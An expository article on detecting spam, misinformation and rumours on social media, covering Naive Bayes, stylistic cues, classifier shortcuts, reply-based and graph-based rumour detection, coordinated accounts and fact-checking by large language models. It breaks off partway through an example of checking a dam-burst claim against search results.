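Naive Bayes, a method that developers of email filters were using in the 1990s, needs only word counts. Suppose that 10% of posts are spam, and that the word "mask" occurs in 4% of spam and 0.1% of other posts. The odds that a random post is spam are 1:9, and the likelihood ratio for "mask" is 4%/0.1%, or 40. Multiplying the two gives odds of 40:9 that a post containing "mask" is spam, which is a probability of 40/49, or about 82%. Counting posts gives the same answer, because in 10,000 posts the word would appear in 40 of the 1,000 spam posts and 9 of the 9,000 others.

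The filter then does the same with the other words in the post. If the post also contains "free", which occurs in 10% of spam and 2% of other posts, the odds rise fivefold to 200:9 and the probability to 96%. If it contains "thanks" instead, which occurs in 1% of spam and 5% of other posts, the odds fall to 8:9 and the probability to 47%.

The method is naive because it multiplies the ratios as if words occurred independently. If every post about masks, honest or not, offered a free one, "free" would add no information once the filter had counted "masks", but the filter would still multiply by five, making its estimate overconfident. The ratios also describe past posts. The figure of 40 depends on ordinary people rarely mentioning masks, which stops being true in an epidemic.

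### The same advertisement in two conversations

Even outside crises, the same words can be spam in one discussion and welcome in another. An advertisement for nappies is a nuisance to someone following an election but may interest new parents. In 2022, researchers introduced the term "context-specific spam" for posts that are unwanted because of the discussion they appear in. They experimented only with advertisements unrelated to the discussion, which they tried to detect from the text alone.

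The researchers collected tweets about parenting, the #MeToo movement and gun violence, and randomly sampled 5,000 from each topic. Three crowdworkers judged whether each tweet was on topic, whether it was an advertisement, and whether it was traditional spam, such as a scam, a malicious link, pornography or gibberish. Off-topic advertisements counted as context-specific spam.

| Conversation | Context-specific spam | Traditional spam | Neither |
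|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | 2,473 | 12 | 2,515 |
| #MeToo | 163 | 118 | 4,719 |
| Gun violence | 145 | 2,559 | 2,296 |

The amount of traditional spam about gun violence depends partly on how spam is defined. The researchers attribute this spam to abusive and vulgar language, which counted because their instructions to the workers listed "inappropriate content" as spam. Few people would call an obscene tweet about guns spam, even if many would find it offensive.

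The researchers then compared simpler classifiers, based on word counts, TF-IDF and embeddings, with a version of BERT first trained on 500,000 unlabelled tweets from the same conversation. BERT did best in all three conversations, and the researchers report its F1 as 0.91. But it beat the best simpler method by only one to five points. The five-point lead came from a test on 56 #MeToo tweets, where it could amount to two or three tweets.

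Moving a detector to a different conversation made a bigger difference. Every classifier did worse on a conversation missing from its training data, and BERT's performance fell more than that of some of the simpler methods. Pre-training BERT on unlabelled tweets from all three conversations did not help. A detector trained on labelled tweets from all three reached an F1 of 0.91 for traditional spam but only 0.84 for context-specific spam. This makes sense because a phishing link is unwelcome in any conversation, whereas the wording of a nappy advertisement doesn't show which conversation it was posted in.

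A detector for a new conversation therefore needs many labeled posts from that conversation. When the researchers cut the parenting and gun-violence training data to 281 spam tweets and 1,124 others, the F1 scores of the best models fell by 19% and 17%.

### Does falsehood have a style?

Some psychologists think that people word invented accounts differently from true ones. Many misinformation detectors build on this idea by measuring emotion, certainty and punctuation. To measure emotion, a program can look up each word's score in a list and combine the scores into a number from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive).

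Fake and real news differ in wording on average. *Fake News Theories* (2026) reports that fake news was more negative, simpler and vaguer than real news, with more question marks, exclamation marks and ellipses in its headlines. Carrasco-Farré compared more than 92,000 articles in 2022 and, in a summary for LSE, reports that several types of misinformation differed significantly from reliable news in emotion and in the effort they take to read. UC Riverside's *Searching for the Truth* (2026) gives figures that appear to come from the same research: fake news was 3% easier to read and 15% less varied in vocabulary, and misinformation appealed to morality 37% more. A 3% difference is easy to detect across 92,000 articles, but it is nearly useless for judging a single article.

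The cues can also indicate the opposite. *Linguistic Patterns in Pandemic-Related Content* (Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao, 2025) compared 7,588 false claims about COVID-19 with general posts about COVID-19 and monkeypox.

| | False COVID-19 claims | General COVID-19 posts | Monkeypox posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks per post | 0.009 | 0.056 | 0.120 |
| US school grade needed to read them | 15.5 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
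| Score for eight words such as "panic" and "crisis" | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The false claims used more frightening words, as expected, but they were much harder to read and had the fewest exclamation marks. A typical popular example claimed, plainly and without excitement, that taking chlorine dioxide helps fight the coronavirus. Sikosana and colleagues suggest that such posts are worded like scientific writing to seem credible. This is plausible, but the false claims came through fact-checking organisations and the other posts came mostly from social media, so part of the difference may come from how people collected and recorded them.

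Styles also change over time. Schlicht (2025), in *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation*, measured the sentiment of 23,786 statements that PolitiFact had checked between 2010 and 2024. False statements were more negative overall than accurate ones. The difference was small in the early years, grew later, and has recently narrowed because accurate statements have also become more negative. Schlicht used PolitiFact's summaries, so the original posts may have differed more.

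The most direct test, *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017), used features of how an article is written, such as common function words, parts of speech, readability scores and the share of quoted text. The training and test articles came from different publishers, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising a publisher's house style. Among articles from strongly partisan outlets, the best style-based classifier found fake news with an F1 of 0.46, lower than the 0.56 it would have scored by calling every article fake.

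The same features were much better at separating strongly partisan articles from mainstream ones (F1 of 0.78) and satire from real news (0.81). A classifier trained without any left-wing articles still recognised 74% of them as partisan, because the far left and far right wrote in similar ways. So an article's style can help identify the kind of publication it comes from, but is of very little use for judging whether it is true. The "fake" group included articles that mixed truth and falsehood, which made the test harder, but misleading posts often mix the two as well.

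Detectors can also mistake genuine news for fake because of its genre. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) gave real articles to four general-purpose language models without outside evidence. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the entertainment stories fake, compared with 12.1% of the hard news, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors, at similar rates for both genres. Lai then had 50 of the entertainment stories rewritten in a sober style. DeepSeek's error rate stayed at 10%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. In many of the mistakes Lai examined, the model had treated claims about private life as impossible to verify or entertainment journalism as inherently unreliable. Fifty articles is a small sample, but these two models seem to have reacted to the subject more than the tone.

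### Names, topics and publishers

Text classifiers nevertheless often score above 90% in tests, partly because they learn who and what the posts are about. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) counted how often posts mentioning particular names on Weibo, a Chinese social network, were fake.

| Name | Share fake, 2010–2017 | Share fake, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 3% of 29 posts | 67% of 144 |
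| Lionel Messi | 0% of 8 | 89% of 95 |
| Hong Kong | 73% of 212 | 27% of 59 |
| Nanjing | 69% of 158 | 8% of 51 |

A classifier trained on the earlier posts could learn to treat Trump's name as a sign of truth, although in later posts it is a sign of falsehood. The early figures for Trump and Messi, unlike those for the two cities, rest on few posts. To keep a classifier from relying on such associations, Zhu and colleagues discount names during training. The problem also occurs outside Weibo. Schlicht ranked the names that appeared most often in false PolitiFact statements and found that the rankings for 2010–2014 and 2020–2024 had a similarity of only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical.

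In FakeNewsNet, the words that most strongly indicated unreliable news included "Brad", "Pitt", "Jenner" and "Jennifer". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the fact-checkers who supplied the labels, because most of the unreliable articles they picked had sensational headlines about celebrities. One article labelled unreliable reproduced celebrities' tweets reacting to a truck attack in New York, and nothing in it seems to justify the label.

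The publisher is an even easier clue for a model to use. In another collection, each article is given the rating of the site that published it. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on a random selection of these articles, and it was 96.9% accurate on others, many from the same sites. On articles from sites absent from the training data, its accuracy averaged 80.4% over five runs and was below 60% in the worst.

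They then shuffled the ratings among the sites at random, so that the label "unreliable" no longer reflected a site's reliability, and divided the articles the original way. RoBERTa still scored 95.0%. It could do this only by identifying which site each article came from and applying the arbitrary label it had learned for that site. The original 96.9% is therefore very weak evidence that the model can recognise unreliable reporting.

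What a classifier memorises does not always go out of date quickly. Zhou and colleagues also trained models on articles from 2018, tested them on articles from each month of 2019, and found no clear decline in performance. They warned that a longer gap, or a major event such as COVID-19, might cause one.

Models can also use tone as a shortcut. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) selected training data in which, for instance, most false posts were negative and most true ones positive, then reversed the pairing in the test data. The accuracy of a BERT-like model fell from 90% to 31% on Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, but barely changed on several other collections. Because the test data were chosen to mislead the model, the low scores don't show how it would do on ordinary posts. Another experiment does support the explanation that the model relied on tone. After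 learning to detect misinformation from texts in which tone indicated the label, the model was up to 27% more accurate on separate tests of whether a text was positive or negative, although it hadn't been trained for that task.

### Rewriting a post to get past the detector

If a detector relies on style, anyone can try to evade it by changing the style, and language models have made this easier. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. Ten detectors built or trained to identify fake news lost between 3 and 32 points of F1. The loss depended heavily on the material; the same detector lost 2.6 points on celebrity gossip and 31.8 on a collection called Labeled Unreliable News. Other papers often quote a larger drop of 38 points, but that result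 is for LLaMA2-13B, a general language model with no training for this task.

Most real attacks would be less effective than this one, because people who spread false stories cannot make reporters rewrite the true ones. To defend against such attacks, Wu and colleagues trained a detector on several rewritten versions of each article and penalised it when it classified them differently.

Wan and colleagues used a language model to change the tone, sentiment or vocabulary of texts from 16 collections. When they trained and tested detectors on the rewritten texts in the ordinary way, accuracy changed only slightly. When they tied a style to one label in training and reversed the link in the test, the average accuracy of the BERT-based detectors fell from around 80% to below 20%. Rewriting therefore reduces accuracy most when a detector has learned to associate a particular style with one label.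 Summarising each text before classifying it recovered some of the lost accuracy. With reversed sentiment, for example, BERT's accuracy rose from 9% to 40%, still far below its normal 78%.

General language models resisted this attack in Wan and colleagues' tests, probably because they had not been trained on the misleading link, but the two models tested were only 54% and 59% accurate even before the attack. Other forms of rewriting can sharply reduce such models' accuracy. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three small models on articles rewritten in the style of reputable papers and tabloids, again with the styles swapped. Accuracy fell from between 59% and 89% on the original articles to between 31% and 41% under the most damaging version of the attack, which is worse than guessing. The models remained confident, so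 a platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would have missed these errors.

Singh and colleagues also tested the models on articles that Wu and colleagues had rewritten in four tones, regardless of whether the articles were true. Neutral and professional versions lowered accuracy only a little, while sensational and emotional ones cut it to between 58% and 83% of its original level. Singh and colleagues suspect that the alarmed tone made all the articles read like fake news. If so, the models would mainly misclassify true reports written in an alarmed tone, but Singh and colleagues did not count errors on true and false articles separately. GPT-3.5 also produced all the rewrites, and its alarmed writing may be unusually uniform.

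Detectors can also mistake real news for fake after a language model has paraphrased it, according to earlier work cited by Lai. Many people now use such models to polish their writing, so a detector that treats machine-like prose as a sign of falsehood will flag many true posts.

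## What do replies and patterns of sharing add?

People who read a false post sometimes know it is false and say so in a reply. A detector that uses replies can draw on this knowledge, which is missing from the post's wording and the author's profile. It can also analyze how a post spreads, since people may share true and false stories differently. But both signals take time to appear and come from other users, some of whom may be working together.

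### Denials after an earthquake

On 27 February 2010, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the coast of Chile, and a tsunami reached the shore within minutes. Official information was scarce, so people used Twitter to share news of missing relatives, closed roads and working petrol stations. They also spread rumours, which Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete first studied in *Twitter under crisis* (2010). Their later paper, *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (2013), gave figures for 14 stories.

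Reliable sources had confirmed seven of the stories and refuted the other seven. The researchers set aside identical retweets and sorted the remaining tweets by hand, according to whether they affirmed, denied or questioned the story. The table leaves out tweets that did none of these.

| Story | Affirm | Deny | Question | Share denying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami warning in Valparaíso | 45 | 605 | 27 | 89% |
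| Footballer's cousin among the victims | 44 | 34 | 2 | 43% |
| Villarrica volcano active | 55 | 79 | 76 | 38% |
| The ship *Huáscar* missing | 54 | 66 | 63 | 36% |
| Water tower broken in Rancagua | 62 | 38 | 20 | 32% |
| Death of the artist Ricardo Arjona | 24 | 12 | 8 | 27% |
| Looting in parts of Santiago | 218 | 2 | 20 | 1% |
| All seven false rumours | 502 | 836 | 216 | 53.8% |
| All seven confirmed truths | 1,123 | 4 | 30 | 0.3% |

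Of the tweets about the true stories, 97.1% affirmed them, compared with 32.3% for the false rumours. However, 605 of the 836 denials were about one rumour, the Valparaíso tsunami warning. Without it, about 52% of the tweets about false rumours affirmed them and 26% denied them.

The pattern doesn't depend entirely on Valparaíso. Denials made up more than a quarter of the tweets about six of the seven false rumours, but no more than 3% of the tweets about any true story. A rule that flagged any story with more than 10% denials would have sorted 13 of the 14 stories correctly.

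A detector that compared affirmations with denials would have missed the false rumour of looting in Santiago, which drew 218 affirmations and only 2 denials. A true report that people were looting a supermarket in Concepción looked much the same, with 149 affirmations and no denials. Perhaps few people could refute the false rumour, because nobody could see every district of Santiago, whereas anyone on the seafront in Valparaíso could see whether a wave had come. People had also just read true reports of looting elsewhere, which may have made the rumour seem plausible.

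Users were sometimes ahead of the authorities, as when they reported a tsunami in the towns of Iloca and Duao that the government had not yet acknowledged. None of the tweets about the tsunami denied it. A detector that relied only on official statements would have classified this story incorrectly.

These figures show less about how soon a detector could have acted. The tweets cover four days, and many of the denials may have come after officials had settled the matter. The researchers also picked the 14 stories by hand, knowing how each had turned out.

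### Predicting what people find credible

Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011), in *Information Credibility on Twitter*, built a classifier that uses people's reactions along with other signals. It judges whole topics instead of single tweets. A monitoring tool detected sudden bursts of keywords on Twitter, and the researchers collected two days of tweets containing those words for each burst. They used four groups of features:

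- Message features describe individual tweets, such as their length, question marks and positive or negative words.
- User features describe the authors, such as how long they have been on Twitter and how many followers they have.
- Topic features summarise the first two groups, for example as the share of tweets that contain a link.
- Propagation features describe the tree of retweets, such as its depth.

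The labels record whether people believed a topic, not whether it was true. Crowdworkers read ten tweets on each topic and chose between "almost certainly true", "likely to be false", "almost certainly false" and "I can't decide". A trial round had also offered "likely to be true", but the workers chose it for almost everything, so the researchers removed it. Seven workers judged each topic, and at least five had to agree. Nobody checked the facts, so a hoax that fooled the workers would count as credible.

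The workers judged 306 topics almost certainly true and put 302 in one of the two "false" categories. A decision tree separated these two groups with 86% accuracy. It first split the topics by how many of their tweets contained a link, because topics with few links tended to seem less credible. Credible topics also had more retweets, authors who were more experienced, and more negative words, perhaps because real news often reports bad events.

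The researchers then trained trees on parts of the feature set. Propagation features gave an accuracy of 76%, text features 74% and user features 73%. Four features that measure how far a single link, hashtag, user mention or author dominates the topic gave 79%. The small advantage for patterns of sharing is probably noise. Every rate reported for this test is a multiple of 1/33, which suggests that it used only 33 topics of each kind. If so, the best set of features classified only four more topics correctly than the worst.

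When the same researchers redesigned the classifier for their 2013 paper, its accuracy was only about 62%. Several things had changed, and they do not isolate the cause of the lower accuracy.

| | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled topics | 608 | 288 |
| Topics counted as not credible | The two "false" labels | All labels except "almost certainly true" |
| Validation | Three-fold cross-validation | Leave-one-out |
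| Best classifier | Decision tree | Logistic regression on 16 features |
| Accuracy | 86% | 62% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the commoner label | 50% | 53% |

The description of the 2013 labels may mean that topics the workers were undecided about now counted as not credible, which would make the task harder. The smaller dataset probably hurt performance too. The new validation method probably didn't, because leave-one-out cross-validation holds back only one topic at a time and so gives the classifier more training data than three-fold cross-validation, which holds back a third of the topics.

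The 2011 figure may have been too high. In the same paper, Castillo and colleagues also tested a classifier that separated news from chat, after enlarging its set of 383 topics threefold by random sampling with replacement. The reported accuracy, 89.121%, is 1,024 out of 1,149, which is three times 383. The enlarged set therefore seems to have supplied both the training and the test topics, so many test topics would have had exact copies in the training data. The researchers don't report enlarging the credibility data this way. However, the credibility figure, 86.0119%, matches 289 correct answers out of 336 but no whole number out of 608, so the test must have differed somewhat from the one described.

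### The classifier meets the earthquake

Castillo and colleagues also tested the 2013 classifier on tweets from the earthquake. They had trained it on English-language topics from ordinary months, so they used only features that work in any language. A clustering program sorted the Spanish tweets into groups, and the researchers and some graduate students in Chile labelled a sample of these. This time, the labels distinguished confirmed truths from false rumours. Only 30 clusters of news remained, and three of them were false.

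| | Flagged as not credible | Classified as credible |
|---|---|---|
| False (3) | 1 | 2 |
| True (27) | 1 | 26 |

The classifier was right about 27 of the 30 clusters, an accuracy of 90%. Calling every cluster credible would have been just as accurate. The classifier flagged two clusters as false rumours and was right about one of them, so it missed two of the three false rumours.

Its AUC was much better, at 0.82. The classifier gave the false cluster the lower credibility score in about 67 of the 81 possible pairs of one false and one true cluster, so a different threshold might have caught more of the false rumours. But each false cluster is in 27 of those pairs, so a change in one false cluster's score could move the AUC by up to 0.33. Three false rumours are too few to support or rule out Castillo and colleagues' description of this as good performance.

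### The shape of a cascade

Researchers have since paid more attention to the cascade, a post together with the reposts and replies that descend from it. Its depth is the length of the longest chain leading back to the original post, and its breadth is the largest number of posts at any one level.

Earlier research on Twitter, summarised in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022), found that the cascades of false rumours were wider and deeper than those of true ones. False rumours' cascades may also grow faster. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) examined posts about COVID-19 and the protests that began in Chile in 2019. False content took two hours to reach 3,000 users, while true content took six.

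These average differences are too small to classify individual cascades reliably. In the Chilean data, false and true content differed most clearly in the size of their reply trees, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.206. This is the largest gap between the two groups in the share of trees below any given size. If a detector flags every tree above a certain size, the share of false trees it catches can therefore exceed the share of true trees it wrongly flags by at most 20.6 percentage points. Balanced accuracy is 50% plus half of that gap, so the best cut-off would reach only about 60%.

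The depth and breadth of a sharing cascade may add little information beyond its size. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) quotes the conclusion of Juul and colleagues that true and false news spread through similar mechanisms and differ mainly in "infectiousness", or how readily people share them. If this is right, false cascades are deeper mostly because they are bigger, and a detector that needs a big cascade can act only after many people have seen the post.

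### How a graph network reads a conversation

A detector can get more information from a cascade by combining its shape with what people write at each point. *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bi-GCN, a widely used model that does this with a graph neural network, which processes a set of points and the links between them.

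Suppose someone posts "The dam has burst" (S). One user replies "Source?" (A), and another replies "False, I'm standing next to it" (B). A third user answers A with "Still no source" (C). Bi-GCN first represents each post by its TF-IDF weights for 5,000 words. It then updates all the posts at once with a step called a graph convolution:

H_k = σ(Â H_{k−1} W_{k−1})

Each row of H_{k−1} contains one post's numbers before the step, and the same row of H_k contains them afterwards. Multiplying by Â mixes each post's numbers with those of its neighbours. W_{k−1} is a table of weights the network learns in training, and σ replaces negative results with zero.

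To build Â, the program starts with a table that has a 1 wherever post *i* receives information from post *j* and a 0 everywhere else. It adds a 1 for each post paired with itself, so that each post keeps some of its own information. It then divides each entry by √(d_i × d_j), where d_i is one plus the number of posts that post *i* receives information from. This keeps posts with many replies from getting very large numbers.

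Here is the calculation for a single number that measures doubt, which is 0 for S and 1 for each of the replies. For simplicity, let W leave the number unchanged. Information first flows upwards, from each reply to the post it answers. S receives from A and B, so its d is 3. A receives from C, so its d is 2, while B and C receive nothing and have a d of 1. After one step:

- S has 0/3 + 1/√(3 × 2) + 1/√(3 × 1) = 0.99.
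- A has 1/2 + 1/√(2 × 1) = 1.21.
- B and C still have 1.

After a second step, S has the value 0.99/3 + 1.21/√6 + 1/√3 = 1.40. The original post's number now also reflects C's doubt, although C replied only to A. In the real model, the learned weights combine thousands of word values into 64 numbers, which have no such simple meaning.

Bi-GCN also runs two steps in the opposite direction, from each post down to its replies. These steps give the network information about what each reply is answering. A reply of "That's false" counts against a rumour when it answers the rumour itself, but supports the rumour when it answers a denial.

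After each step, the model attaches the original post's numbers to those of every other post, because the original usually contains the most information. It then averages the numbers over all posts, separately for each direction, and joins the two averages. A final layer turns the result into a probability for each label. Training randomly removes a fifth of the links on each pass so that the model can't depend on a few particular ones.

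Bian and colleagues tested Bi-GCN on two collections of Twitter rumours and one from Weibo. The Twitter collections have four labels (true rumour, false rumour, unverified rumour and non-rumour), so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Bi-GCN was 88.6% accurate on Twitter15, the first of these collections, compared with 45.4% for a decision tree with hand-picked features, based on the one from 2011.

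Other researchers have run the same model, Bi-GCN, and got lower scores. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) did so in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, even though they also split the data at random for this comparison. Xia and Jia (2026) did so in *RumorGuard*, where they used Bi-GCN as a baseline for a new model.

| Accuracy | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | Weibo |
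|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN, as Bian and colleagues reported it | 88.6% | 88.0% | 96.1% |
| Bi-GCN, rerun by Mu and colleagues | 83.8% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Bi-GCN, rerun by Xia and Jia | 83.7% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| RumorGuard | 88.3% | 88.2% | 95.6% |

RumorGuard learns to score each post in a cascade by how useful it is for detecting rumors, and gives irrelevant posts less weight. In training, it draws two samples of mostly high-scoring posts and one of mostly low-scoring posts from the same cascade, and learns to summarize the first two similarly and the third differently. It beats Xia and Jia's own rerun of Bi-GCN, the fairer comparison, by about five or six points. But its scores are almost identical to those Bian and colleagues published for Bi-GCN nearly seven years earlier.

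Bi-GCN can move information across only two links in its two steps. *TRGCN* (2026) shows a cascade from Twitter15 in which posts at the fifth level still led to many others, and proposes a hybrid network to capture such long-range links and the order of the posts.

These models may not get most of their accuracy from the replies. Mu and colleagues removed the original posts from the input and concluded that current detectors rely too heavily on those posts and too little on the conversation around them. Bian and colleagues' tests fit this conclusion, since every version of their model, Bi-GCN, did worse without the step that adds the original post's features. Like any other text classifier, a model that mostly recognises the original post tends to do worse on rumours newer than its training data. Bi-GCN's accuracy does fall on newer rumours, sharply so on the Twitter collections.

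### The cost of waiting

A new post has no replies to analyze. Xia and Jia found that all the models they tested had relatively low accuracy at that point and improved substantially as comments arrived. On Twitter16, however, several of the older models became slightly less accurate after 12 hours, probably because the later comments were less relevant.

The replies a post receives in its first hour may often be enough to detect a rumor. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) reports that most posts received many of their replies within that hour. On two of three collections, a detector that used only those early replies did nearly as well as one that used all the replies. The detector needed more replies on the third collection, which combined material from several sources.

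Even an hour's delay in detecting a rumor can be harmful. After a knife attack in Southport, England, in July 2024, false claims that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant began to circulate within two hours, and riots followed. Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2025) use this case in *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* to argue that the detector itself should determine when there is enough information to classify a claim. Most earlier tests had fixed the waiting time in advance.

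In their system, a small neural network, the agent, reads the posts about a claim as they arrive. After each one, it chooses whether to keep waiting or to stop and have a large language model judge the claim. To train the agent, the researchers ran the language model after every post on 50 labelled examples, so they knew when its answers were right. They took three patterns of behaviour from these runs:

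- A cautious expert stops once the language model has the right answer and will not change it later.
- An eager expert stops at the first right answer, even if the model later changes its mind.
- A misleading expert stops once the model has settled on a wrong answer.

The agent learns to imitate the first two, giving more weight to the cautious one, and to avoid behaving like the third. The table shows its results with GPT-4o mini as the language model. The F1 scores are averages over rumours and non-rumours.

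| Collection | F1, first post only | F1, with the agent | Share of posts read |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | 0.60 | 0.65 | 21% |
| TWITTER | 0.54 | 0.70 | 53% |
| BEARD | 0.45 | 0.55 | 55% |
| Twitter-COVID-19 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 37% |

Reading further posts helped a lot on TWITTER but hardly at all on the COVID-19 rumours. All the scores are low, but GPT-4o mini is far weaker than the models of 2026, so the gains are more informative than the scores. The share of posts the agent read on TWITTER also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points over five runs, so it must have waited far longer in some runs than in others.

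The share of posts a detector has read is also an imperfect measure of delay. It could read half the replies within minutes if most come in the first hour, but it could wait days for half the replies in a slow conversation.

Agents trained to decide when to stop reading posts did not transfer well to a new crisis. Zeng and colleagues trained agents on the PHEME and TWITTER collections, which predate the pandemic, and tested them on the COVID-19 rumours. The F1 scores were 0.52 and 0.55, below the 0.58 that the language model achieved from the first post alone. The agent trained on PHEME stopped after reading only 2% of the posts.

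One older result is weak evidence that classifiers don't need to wait for more information and do better with less. When Castillo and colleagues gave their 2013 classifier only the tweets from before a topic's first burst, its accuracy on credibility rose from 62% to 75%. However, they tested it only on topics that their other classifier had labelled as news, and they don't report keeping those topics out of the training data.

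### Accounts that act together

Someone who controls a few hundred accounts can fake the reactions that these detectors depend on. The accounts can affirm a false story, deny a true one, or retweet either until it looks popular. Checking each account separately may reveal nothing, but comparing them can still expose the group, because people acting independently rarely do so many of the same things.

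In *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), Elmas, Silva and colleagues looked for such groups in 4.5 million tweets, nearly all posted in the first ten weeks of the war that began in October 2023. For each account, they listed the accounts it had retweeted and the hashtags, links, words and images it had used. They weighted these items by TF-IDF, which gives rare items more weight. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) explains that repeated retweets of unpopular tweets may be suspicious, whereas all sorts of people retweet a very popular one.

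The next step is to measure how similar each pair of accounts is. Suppose that accounts P and Q have each retweeted a celebrity and the same two obscure accounts, while R has retweeted the celebrity and a different obscure account. Give the celebrity a weight of 0.1 and each obscure account a weight of 5. With columns for the celebrity and the three obscure accounts, P and Q are both (0.1, 5, 5, 0) and R is (0.1, 0, 0, 5). Cosine similarity multiplies two such lists item by item, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the lists:

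similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

P and Q have a similarity of 1, the maximum. The similarity of P and R is 0.01 / (7.07 × 5.00), or about 0.0003. Without the weights, P and R would have had a similarity of 0.41, merely because both had retweeted the celebrity and neither had retweeted many others.

Elmas and colleagues kept only the most similar pairs, one in every 100,000, and linked the accounts in each. They found 11 clusters of at least six linked accounts, with about 540 accounts in all. Some clusters had retweeted the same accounts and others had used the same wording. Shared hashtags, links and images produced no pairs similar enough to keep.

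Other researchers use different traces. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) includes retweets made within ten seconds of the original post, which people rarely do repeatedly by hand. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) adapts the approach to video, for example by linking users who repeatedly combine their own videos with videos from the same people.

Coordination is a poor sign of falsehood. Elmas and colleagues examined 191 posts that at least five accounts in the same cluster had retweeted, and found only 12 to be misleading. These were concentrated in three clusters, one of which, with eight accounts, had spread a video of a 2013 student protest in Egypt as evidence that Al Jazeera had staged scenes of dead bodies in Gaza. Most of the other clusters were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. In one, the accounts had all posted the same sentence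 from a Quaker lobbying group's campaign asking the US Congress to press for a ceasefire.

The count of 12 misleading posts could be too low or too high. GPT-5.2 screened all 191 posts, and one of the researchers checked only those it flagged, so the count leaves out any misleading posts the model missed. Six of the 12 may not be misleading, because they concern who was responsible for an explosion at a Gaza hospital, which investigators still dispute.

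The method also can't show that anyone organised a cluster. The researchers keep a fixed share of the most similar pairs, so they will always find some, even on a network where everyone acts independently. A cluster might consist of paid accounts or devoted supporters of the same cause, so a platform would need other evidence before removing it.

Even accounts that really are coordinated may not reach many people. In the war data, the accounts that the clusters promoted generally got little engagement from anyone else. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) found that coordinated accounts had limited influence on cascades in the United Kingdom, but in several other campaigns they had at least as much estimated influence as accounts chosen for their central position in the network.

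## Can a large language model judge whether a post is true?

Account data, wording and replies give only indirect clues about whether a claim is true. A large language model can address the claim itself, because its training text includes much of what people have written about subjects such as dams, police forces and presidents. To detect misinformation, developers ask the model directly whether a claim is true, give it search results to check the claim against, or have it produce reasons or scores for a smaller classifier.

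### Asking the model directly

In direct prompting, a developer sends the model a post with an instruction such as "Is this true? Answer true, false or unsure." This requires no labelled examples or web access. It works best when a claim conflicts with something widely known. For example, a model can easily flag the warning "Police confirm bigger quake at 4 pm" as soon as it appears, because nobody can predict the hour of an earthquake.

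Political claims are harder to judge. DeVerna and Yan (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models did poorly when relying on memory, and versions that reason at length before answering did hardly better, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a missing fact. However, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford Cyber Policy Center, explains that the models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which is much harder than separating true from false. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

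A model's general knowledge comes from training data that ends on a set date, the training cut-off, so it doesn't cover later events, such as an earthquake that happened this morning. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) lists the cut-offs that companies state for nine models in use in late 2026. The latest is June 2026, for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and the other six are April 2026 or earlier.

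In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied why models with web search still give outdated answers. They collected 225 facts that had changed after mid-February 2026, such as who runs a company, which club a footballer plays for and what a drug's label advises. They also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with no web access to estimate how much a model could work out without searching. It answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly.

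A model can also mistake something new for something fake. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could tell genuine academic references from invented ones. Mistral Large wrongly flagged 25% of the genuine references in the main test and 79% of the genuine recent ones. It also caught more of the invented references in the recent set, but only because it flagged nearly everything there. Two Claude models with later training cut-offs showed no such rise in false alarms. Although the test used references rather than posts, a true report of a surprising event poses the same problem, since nothing in the model's training supports it.

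### Checking a claim against evidence

Retrieval-based checking gives the model current information. A typical system works in five steps:

1. It extracts the claim, dropping opinions and splitting the post into statements that evidence could support or contradict.
2. It turns each statement into search queries.
3. It selects the most useful results, judging them by relevance, source and date.
4. It compares each statement with the selected evidence.
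5. It gives a verdict or abstains, meaning that it declines to give one.

Suppose that at 14:05, a few hours after an earthquake, someone posts "Harwick Dam has burst, everyone in the valley get out". The claim is easy to extract. At 14:10 a search finds the following:

| Source | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper | Two years ago | Engineers have repaired the dam and it is sound |
| Water company | 09:30 today | The earthquake did not damage the dam |
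| 40 social media posts | The last five minutes | The dam has burst |

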